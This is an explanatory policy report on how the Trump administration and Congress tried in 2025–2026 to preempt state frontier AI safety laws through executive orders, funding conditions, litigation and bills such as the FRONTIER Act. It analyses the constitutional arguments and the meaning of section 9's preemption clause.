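Executive Order 14409 is the main federal offer of practical help to states. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to issue directives and guidance through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. According to the Federal Register, one aim was to "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities. Where appropriate, the tools could include covered frontier models.

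A county could use such a model to search the software that controls its water pumps for flaws before a criminal does. This could be very valuable to a county with two computer specialists and no money for outside experts, but somebody must also repair the flaws without interrupting the water supply. The order separately sets up a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order does not mention state governments as members.

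The order does not guarantee help to any state. It provides no money, makes all its instructions "subject to the availability of appropriations" and creates no right that a state could enforce in court. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so help to states must come as guidance, services or access that they can decline. A developer must also be willing to supply the model.

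### Shared wording, separate enforcement

States have coordinated mainly by copying one another's definitions and thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes of Illinois. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes a statement that New York's law creates a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lags behind. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework led by states.

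This agreement came partly from political pressure. MultiState writes that New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the legislature's bill unless California's text replaced it, and Andrews writes that the technology industry had also pushed for changes. The shared wording still helps developers, because their lawyers can interpret most definitions once for all three states. But it does not mean that officials in those states work together.

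In one respect, the states cooperate more readily with the federal government than with each other. Their equivalence clauses accept federal rules but not another state's, so a report to California does not meet Illinois's requirement. California's list of officials who may receive its incident reports includes the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own. Illinois uses almost the same list. California officials could clearly send a report of a dangerous loss of control to the federal government, but it is unclear whether the law allows them to send it to Illinois.

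The inquiry into OpenAI by 15 Republican attorneys general is better evidence of joint action, although none of them enforces a frontier law. The three states that have such laws could start with a common form for reporting incidents, which would be simpler than a joint inquiry. The laws' definitions already match, so officials could agree on the form without waiting for Congress or amending the laws.

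## How has the executive branch tried to displace state AI laws?

Since July 2025, the Trump administration has used funding threats, lawsuits, agency guidance and political pressure against state AI laws. By early December 2026, it had not displaced any of the three frontier laws, and no court had ruled on its legal theories. It had more success through politics. A Utah frontier bill died after the White House opposed it, and Colorado replaced its main AI act before a court ruled on federal and private lawsuits against it.

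| Measure | What it could do in law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan's funding advice | Guide agencies; it binds no state | Carried forward in Executive Order 14365 |
| Justice Department task force | Ask courts to strike down state laws | Merged into a broader task force; no ruling |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws | Trigger other steps in the order | Due in March; apparently unpublished |
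| Broadband condition | Cost listed states money, if federal law allows | Guidance late; no state is known to have lost money |
| FCC disclosure standard | Displace state disclosure rules, if Congress has given the FCC that power | Waiting for the Commerce list |
| Legislative framework | Recommend a statute to Congress | Not enacted |
| FTC policy statement | Interpret an existing statute | Proposed, not final |

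### The case for one national rule

President Trump gave his reasons for seeking to limit state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business outside the state. He also described a race with foreign adversaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "pass/fail versus China" at the signing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

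The argument about start-ups is based on fixed costs. If a company spent $200,000 a year on lawyers for each state's AI laws, complying in all fifty states would cost it $10 million a year. That is half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. A patchwork of state laws could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

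The argument that one state's law affects people in other states is especially strong for frontier models, because a developer sells much the same model everywhere. If New York had kept its original ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a developer could have left New York or changed its plans for the whole country. Most would have found New York too valuable to leave. New York's legislators, who lack the classified evidence that federal testers have, would then have set the rule for Texans, who cannot vote them out.

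This case is most persuasive against state laws that contradict one another or control which models a company may release. It is weaker against the three frontier laws, which are largely uniform, fall mainly on large companies and leave release decisions to the developer. It also mainly supports passing a federal statute. In the order, Trump wrote that his administration must work with Congress to create a national standard, but should restrain the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until then.

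### From funding advice to a presidential order

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House advised against directing AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations". It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" (Bracewell, 2025). The White House also wanted the FCC to examine whether state AI rules obstructed its work. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against a pause on state AI laws, so the plan put some of the pressure on states that Congress had declined to apply. However, the plan's advice to agencies cannot by itself take money from a state.

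After a second attempt to override state laws failed in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December. It gave officials these tasks:

1. The Attorney General sets up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department publishes an evaluation within 90 days that identifies "onerous" state laws and cases for the task force.
3. Commerce makes states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
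4. Within 90 days of the list, the FCC starts to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, explains when that law overrides state rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
6. White House advisers draft a recommendation for Congress.

The Justice Department met its deadline. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, with members from the department's Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Creating the task force did not change any company's legal duties, because it still had to choose a law, sue and win. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the task force with airline deregulation, where Congress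 itself barred states from regulating fares and routes.

In October, Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the group into a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force mostly focuses on foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it also coordinates civil lawsuits the department brings over AI. It can therefore still sue states.

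Commerce missed its 11 March deadline for publishing the evaluation. National Law Review (2026) described the evaluation as incomplete that spring, and the department does not appear to have published it since. The delay has held up much of the order, because the FCC's 90 days start only when the evaluation's list is published and the broadband condition applies only to states on that list.

### Could the government withhold broadband money?

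The money comes from a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. After the administration cut construction costs, about $21 billion remained. Trump's condition applies to "non-deployment" funds, which states can spend on purposes other than building networks, such as training workers. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million left for these purposes, more than ten times what it received for construction, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

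Bullock thinks the executive order's funding section has more potential to affect state legislation than any other part of the order. He cites two analysts who argued that small conservative states need the money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. A legislator in a state that needs the money has a strong reason to drop an AI bill, even if the funding condition might later fail in court. If the analysts are right, the threat would work best in states that have no frontier AI law.

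The legal basis for the broadband funding condition is doubtful, because Congress controls federal spending. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but said that such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the funds. Congress wrote no condition about AI laws into the broadband programme. Trump tried to supply the connection by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. But SB 53's disclosure rules for a handful of AI developers seem unlikely to make it harder to lay cable in New Hampshire. The order also applies the condition only as far as federal law allows, so it might not apply at all.

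For other grants, agencies could ask a state to promise not to enforce its AI law during the grant period. A state that accepted a five-year grant on those terms would keep its law but could not enforce it for five years. The administration has already offered a similar deal on internet regulation. It gave California until 1 November 2026 to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant on terms that would prevent the state from enforcing its internet rules for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

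Commerce approved every state's construction plan over the summer, but on 30 September senators from both parties were still asking for guidance on the remaining money. That guidance will have to identify which states lose access to it because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

### How Utah's frontier bill died

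Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once managed technology sales at Google, wrote Utah's HB 286. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the other frontier laws and put its heaviest duties on developers that earned at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. Developers of chatbots with a million monthly users would have needed a child protection plan if children could foreseeably use the chatbot.

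On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called an "unfixable bill". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The letter did not legally bind Utah's senators. But Commerce was due to name the states with "onerous" AI laws within a month, so senators who cared about broadband money had a reason to be cautious. There is no public evidence that the money determined the outcome, and a Republican legislature might have deferred to a Republican president anyway.

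The child protection plan did not save the bill, even though Trump's order says that the recommendation to Congress must not propose overriding state child safety laws. Bullock points out that this exception covers only the recommendation. It does not restrict lawsuits, funding conditions or letters from White House staff.

Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in the June primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to his dispute with the White House, but the dispute did not keep him from winning. He joins the Utah Senate in 2027 and could introduce the bill again.

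### The March 2026 framework

The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March. National Law Review describes it as four pages of recommendations on seven themes, which impose no duties and preempt no state law. The administration wants Congress to favour national uniformity and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating an AI regulator. It also opposes state laws that, in its view, regulate how companies develop models. SB 53 could easily fit that description because its duties apply to developers, while a law about how employers use AI would be less likely to fit it.

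The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Still, the framework has the soundest legal theory of the executive branch's measures, because the White House is asking Congress, which has the power to displace state law, to do so.

### How Colorado came to replace its act

Trump's order singled out Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI. In his view, the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. State attorney general Phil Weiser promised to fight any attempt to punish Colorado. In MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*, he said that, without Congress, the President had no free-standing authority to challenge state AI laws or punish states for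 them. He seems right about punishment but overstates the limits on legal challenges. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law, as it did with much of Arizona's immigration law in 2012.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department then each sued over Colorado's act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

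The federal government therefore got much of what it wanted without having to prove that the act was unlawful. The litigation probably added pressure, though how much is unclear from the replacement alone. The litigation also set no precedent, so another state with a similar law still does not know whether it would win. That uncertainty is a reason to give way if the state faces a long and expensive lawsuit.

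### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July, sixteen weeks after its deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement applies the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices to AI. The FTC argues that consumers expect an AI system to pursue the aims they have given it, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers the answers towards an ideological aim. If a state law requires that steering, the FTC says the law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the Act.

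The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) again used Colorado as its example, seven weeks after the state had replaced its AI act. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the rules at the centre of the dispute were already gone. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado had "recently revised" the act, but still treats compliance with it as a possible reason for deception.

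Suppose Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer, sells a hiring tool that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. The tool gives women lower scores on average, so Larkfield adjusts the scores to comply with a state discrimination law. On the FTC's theory, the adjustment deceives employers who thought they were buying the most accurate prediction available. But Larkfield could explain the adjustment in its contract, and the FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may avoid deception. Larkfield could then comply with both laws, which would give the state a good argument that they do not conflict.

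Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC framed its statement as guidance rather than a rule. The FTC's best reply is that it needs no new power, because Congress passed the FTC Act and state laws that conflict with a federal statute must give way. A court would decide whether such a conflict exists, and since 2024 federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

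EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and its allies raised broader objections. They argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making the commission a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. They also said that vague standards would let officials put improper pressure on developers. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

### Would the constitutional arguments succeed?

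The task force can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution directly. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. Most affected farms were in other states, and producers said the ban would change farming nationwide. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge. Bullock reads the majority opinion to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders. SB 53 does not do that, and many of the companies that bear its costs are Californian.

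Critics of state AI laws therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which struck down Arizona's requirement that cantaloupes grown there be packed there. Under *Pike*, even a neutral law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act would add little safety for their cost. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment for legislators and that the *Pike* court distinguished safety laws from the packing requirement.

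*Pike* challenges remain possible, since four justices would have let the pork producers' case continue. A state ban on releasing certain models would be more exposed to such a challenge than SB 53, because it could place a very large burden on people outside the state. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan, which most large developers already had, is a much smaller burden.

A free speech challenge is probably the more serious threat to the frontier laws, because they mostly require disclosure. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it thought the state was making them express opinions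 on contested subjects. A developer could make the same argument against having to report on catastrophic risk, which experts also dispute.

California would have a good reply, because governments can often require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. Test results, and whether an outside evaluator took part, are closer to a food label than to an opinion on hate speech. The state also lets each developer choose its thresholds and explain them in its own words. The framework's account of which risks are serious is harder to defend as plain fact, so a court could uphold some disclosure duties and strike down others.

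### Has the administration acted against the frontier laws?

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, although SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticised SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", but the signed version mentioned neither. Bullock then lowered his estimate of how likely officials were to target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Commerce could still put SB 53 on the list.

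The FTC's theory hardly applies to these laws, because they do not tell a developer what its model must say. The commission also has no objection to companies preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane (2026). An FCC disclosure standard would threaten the laws more directly, since it would cover the same subject as SB 53. But the FCC would first have to show that Congress had given it power over what AI developers publish about their safety tests. The Supreme Court's 1986 ruling that an agency cannot give itself power would be a serious obstacle.

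The administration opposes state bills such as HB 286, although it also asks companies for safety tests and outside audits. Its requests differ mainly in that they come from the federal government and companies can refuse them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

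The administration seems to object more to states controlling frontier models than to government control itself. When he signed Executive Order 14365, Trump said developers needed "a central source of approval", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). None of the three state laws requires a developer to get a model approved, but the Commerce Department came close to licensing when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

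## What would the bills in Congress do to state safety laws?

Congress can displace state AI laws, which the President cannot do by executive order alone. Congress has not done so, but its members have considered four approaches since 2025. The earliest would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. The latest would let a state keep a frontier safety law that protects the public better than the federal one.

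| Design | Status | SB 53's framework duty | Illinois's audits | A new state law in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Removed by the Senate | Unenforceable until 2035 | Same | Same |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Draft | Probably unenforceable for three years | Same | Same, if it regulates how companies develop models |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 (July 2026) | Bill | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Same | Barred on three subjects |
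| Rep. Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Outline without bill text | Survives if "more protective" | Same | Same |

The last column assumes that the state passes its law after Congress passes the federal one.

### From a moratorium to a bargain

Republicans put the moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), it would have displaced every state AI law that was not generally applicable and put "essentially nothing" in its place. States could still have used ordinary fraud laws to prosecute a fraudster who used a chatbot, but they could not have enforced laws written for AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If it had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months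 later. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November.

In the Great American AI Act draft, Rep. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, agreed to federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment, and in exchange Rep. Trahan accepted limits on state law. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

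For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer does before deploying a model, including setting training objectives and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds. The framework that SB 53 requires is largely about those decisions, and an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had kept to them. So both requirements would probably have been unenforceable during those three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override Illinois's law, but that is hard to reconcile with the definition. State rules on incidents after release were more likely to survive, because the draft exempted "post-deployment activities".

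It was unclear how many other state laws the draft would displace. Some commentators thought it covered only the three frontier laws. Bullock would have welcomed a draft that only replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones, but he expected courts to read the clause more broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have had no close precedent. For instance, a state might require companies to train companion chatbots not to encourage suicide. Most people would call that a child safety law, but a company could have argued that the draft displaced it because it also sets a training objective. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court, Broadband Breakfast reported.

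### Three meanings of "new"

The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks after the draft, would displace fewer state laws but has no expiry date. Under section 9 of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects. These are disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A court could read "new" in at least three ways:

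- An obligation is new if the state created it after Congress passed the act.
- An obligation is new if it adds to what federal law already requires.
- Every state obligation in the three subjects is new, including those in force today.

If "new" refers to time, SB 53's framework duty would remain in force, but California could not tighten it. Illinois's audit requirement is harder to classify because legislators created it in 2026, but developers do not have to comply until 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a developer could argue that its obligation was new because it had not yet begun. Illinois would reply that the obligation dates from the law that created it.

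If "new" refers to content, states could repeat the federal duties but not add to them. Most of SB 53's framework duty would survive because the federal bill lists much the same topics. Illinois's audit requirement would survive for companies that also need a federal audit. A state could not require a framework to cover an extra topic, or require an audit of a company that the federal law exempts.

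The sponsors seem to intend the third meaning, since the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Lori Trahan's office describes section 9 as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But that reading would make the word "new" redundant, and courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect. The sponsors could point to the word "enforce", since states enforce laws they already have. This supports their reading only slightly, because Congress would need the same word to stop a state from enforcing a law it had passed in defiance of the ban.

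The first meaning seems the most natural, but it would defeat the sponsors' purpose of creating a single national standard. Three states would keep their rules, and the other 47 could not copy them.

Section 9 does not assign any official to decide which state laws it displaces, so courts would have to decide. Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer, might stop publishing its framework the day after the bill became law. California's attorney general would sue for a penalty, and Larkfield would cite section 9 in its defence. Courts in California and Illinois could reach opposite conclusions, and appeals might take years. Congress could avoid this by listing the state laws it wants to displace.

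The bill's timing is also a problem. If it became law on 1 July 2027, section 9 would apply immediately, but large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire their first compliance auditor. On the sponsors' reading, no government could enforce a framework duty during that year. According to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) praised the bill but wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready. That change would be easy to make, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

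### What section 9 leaves to the states

States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and decide what AI their own agencies buy. Purchasing decisions could give states strong influence over developers. California, for example, could buy models only from developers that publish a safety plan and pass an audit. A developer that wanted the contract would have to comply, though it might sue if the condition covered models it was not selling to the state.

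SB 53's whistleblower protections should survive under any interpretation, because whistleblower protection is not one of the three subjects. Their survival matters because the FRONTIER Act has no such protections. The June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. As Bullock pointed out, a model can become dangerous without anyone breaking the law, and the draft would not have protected an employee who reported such a danger.

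Section 9 may also leave room for a stricter kind of law. A ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the one in New York's original RAISE Act, does not require a developer to disclose anything, hire an auditor or report an incident, so on a plain reading it falls outside the three subjects. A developer would argue that the ban obstructs the federal scheme of emergency orders, but the clause that makes those orders the only way to restrict such a model applies only to federal officials. New York could then ban a model but not ask for a safety report on it, an odd result that the sponsors probably did not intend. The June draft would have displaced the ban for three years, because its definition of development included deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

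### When is a state law "more protective"?

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline that would change section 9 from a ceiling on state protections into a floor. The bill would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. She has not released the full text. It is fairly easy to tell which of two laws is more protective when they differ in only one respect. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, a state's 48-hour deadline for the same incidents is more protective and a 15-day deadline is less so. The comparison is harder for real laws, which differ in several respects at once.

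The FRONTIER Act goes further than California's SB 53 on audits, penalties and the reporting of stolen weights, but SB 53 has whistleblower protections. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it would probably find SB 53 weaker. If it compared them provision by provision, California would keep the provisions that go further than the federal ones. It would probably still lose its framework duty, because federal officials could set minimum requirements for frameworks and California cannot.

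Illinois's audit duty is so close to the federal one that a court might find them equally strict, and the final wording of the federal bill could then decide whether the audits continue. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as sparing only state laws that are more protective, which would displace Illinois's duty. Politico, as reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), described the revision as displacing only less stringent laws, which would leave Illinois's duty in place.

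Utah could provide the first test of a new federal law. State representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill, HB 286, in the coming session, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His last version gave developers 15 days to report an incident, so a federal minimum standard would replace that deadline with 72 hours. It also gave whistleblowers a right to sue, which would go further than the FRONTIER Act. Under section 9 as introduced, Utah could not require the public safety plan or the incident reports, but it could keep the whistleblower provision and the plan for protecting children who use chatbots.

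Some state and federal rules are hard to compare. A state might require a report within 24 hours, but only if somebody was hurt. The federal rule would allow 72 hours and cover a stolen model that had not yet hurt anyone. Under its own rule, the state would learn of injuries sooner but would not be told about the theft. Congress could let both rules apply wherever a developer can comply with both. In this example, the developer would report injuries to the state within 24 hours and other incidents to the federal government within 72 hours.

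Whoever applied the test would have a lot of influence. A Commerce Department official could decide quickly, but an administration hostile to state regulation could find that almost every state law was weaker. Courts would be more independent but much slower. A reasonable compromise would be to leave a state law in force until a court found it weaker, so that delay would not leave a gap in protection.

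### Which companies count as large?

The June draft used the states' revenue test of more than $500 million. The FRONTIER Act instead counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A developer counts as very large, and would also need an independent verification organization, if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

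A start-up that has trained a frontier model and, over three years, had $100 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI would count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Both figures are twice what the Act requires. The start-up would have to publish and follow a framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. It is not large under the states' test, which requires five times its three-year revenue in a single year. In California it therefore has only a smaller developer's duties, which do not include a framework.

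The federal test seems better, since a company that spends $2 billion on AI can build a dangerous model even if no customers are paying for it yet. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the test as a way to focus on a handful of companies and spare smaller innovators (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

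But the federal test would also exempt some companies that the states cover. For example, a retailer that earns $600 million a year might train a frontier model and spend $900 million on AI over three years. It would be a large developer under California law but not under the FRONTIER Act, because its spending is below the Act's $1 billion threshold. If section 9 displaced SB 53, no government could require the retailer to publish a framework.

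The gap arises because the framework and audit duties apply only to large frontier developers, while section 9 protects any "artificial intelligence developer", which includes anyone who builds or owns a model, however small. The gap could grow, because the Commerce Department could raise the revenue, spending and computing thresholds. If the spending threshold rose to $3 billion, the start-up would lose its federal duties as a large developer, and a state could not impose new ones to replace them. Congress could close the gap by limiting section 9 to companies that have the corresponding federal duty. A floor would largely close it too, if a court compared the laws company by company.

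### The arguments over one standard

When the bill was introduced, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard". She later outlined a federal floor, giving up part of that promise because states could add to the standard. Obernolte wanted to give developers "clear rules of the road" and has not agreed to the change. Both sponsors had reason to compromise from the start. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that overriding state AI laws would require a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

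Trade groups make the fullest case for uniform national rules. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. He also warned that some services could withdraw from states where complying became too difficult. These are good reasons for a national rule where state laws conflict, but the three frontier laws largely agree.

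CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, not only safety laws, and ending Larkfield's duty to publish a safety plan in California is unlikely to make a hospital or a bank adopt AI much faster.

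For developers, the best argument for a ceiling is that they would have one definition of an incident to apply instead of several. But the FRONTIER Act would also subject the largest developers to daily penalties, emergency orders and outside judgment of their safeguards, none of which SB 53 imposes. A company that already complies with three similar state laws might reasonably prefer no federal law. Lori Trahan's office published praise for the bill from safety groups, researchers and policy institutes, but not from any AI developer.

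Safety organisations mostly opposed the June draft's preemption clause but responded much more favourably to the FRONTIER Act. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that state lawmakers had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, called the rewritten bill a step in the right direction but thought some important problems remained.

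Bullock gives the best reason for a federal law, which is that an agency cannot build up the necessary experts and experience in a few months. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government will have to deal with it, so it should start now with transparency and audits. Federal rules could also improve on what states get from developers today. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

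Bullock thought the draft's preemption would do more harm than its federal rules would do good, but he later called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. His argument about capacity supports adding a federal law equally well whether or not the state laws stay in place. He also doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritize the work. If it didn't, a federal ceiling on state rules would prevent the states from making up for its neglect.

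State lawmakers argue that they can respond to new risks faster than Congress. Fiefia criticised the three-year freeze in the June draft by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to section 9, which would last until Congress repealed it. He does accept that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That is close to the division in section 9, even though his own bill deals with catastrophic risk.

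Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct contradictions between state and federal law. If Congress did match the strongest state, a federal floor, which lets states require more, would add little burden for developers at first because no state would yet do so.

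A federal floor would add to developers' costs later, when states added requirements. A developer can satisfy several deadlines by meeting the shortest, but if three states each required an audit by an auditor they had approved, it might have to pay for three audits. A floor would work best if Congress let states set stricter rules but made them accept a common form and a common audit report. That would preserve most of what state lawmakers want and remove much of the paperwork the industry complains about.

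### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July and was still pending in September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

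The next version will probably be closer to a floor. Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. House Democrats could pass it without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. President Trump could also veto the bill. He has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating how companies develop models, and a floor would let them continue. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Trump might be more likely to sign a bill that kept the ceiling, but that bill would lose Democratic support.

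It will also compete with other proposals for attention. Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and Rep. Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut their systems down. Committee leaders are already defending their jurisdictions against a proposed select panel on AI. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do it quickly. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joins the House in January and may get to vote on whether to displace it.

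State legislatures may act before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and now hold 30 governorships. If Congress passed section 9 with the word "new" unchanged, and courts read it as "later", every frontier law states had already enacted would survive. A state that wants its own rules therefore has a reason to pass them early in 2027.

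## How do these goals relate to earlier US policy on technology and security?

Federal agencies have been trying since the 1960s to work out when they can trust a complicated computer system, and much of the current work on AI continues that effort. Congress has also had to decide how much power to leave to the states over other hazards. It gave federal officials control of radiation safety at nuclear plants, protected stricter state rules for chemical plants and let California set its own limits on car exhaust. It has never passed a general law on notifying people about data breaches.

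### Proving that a computer deserved trust

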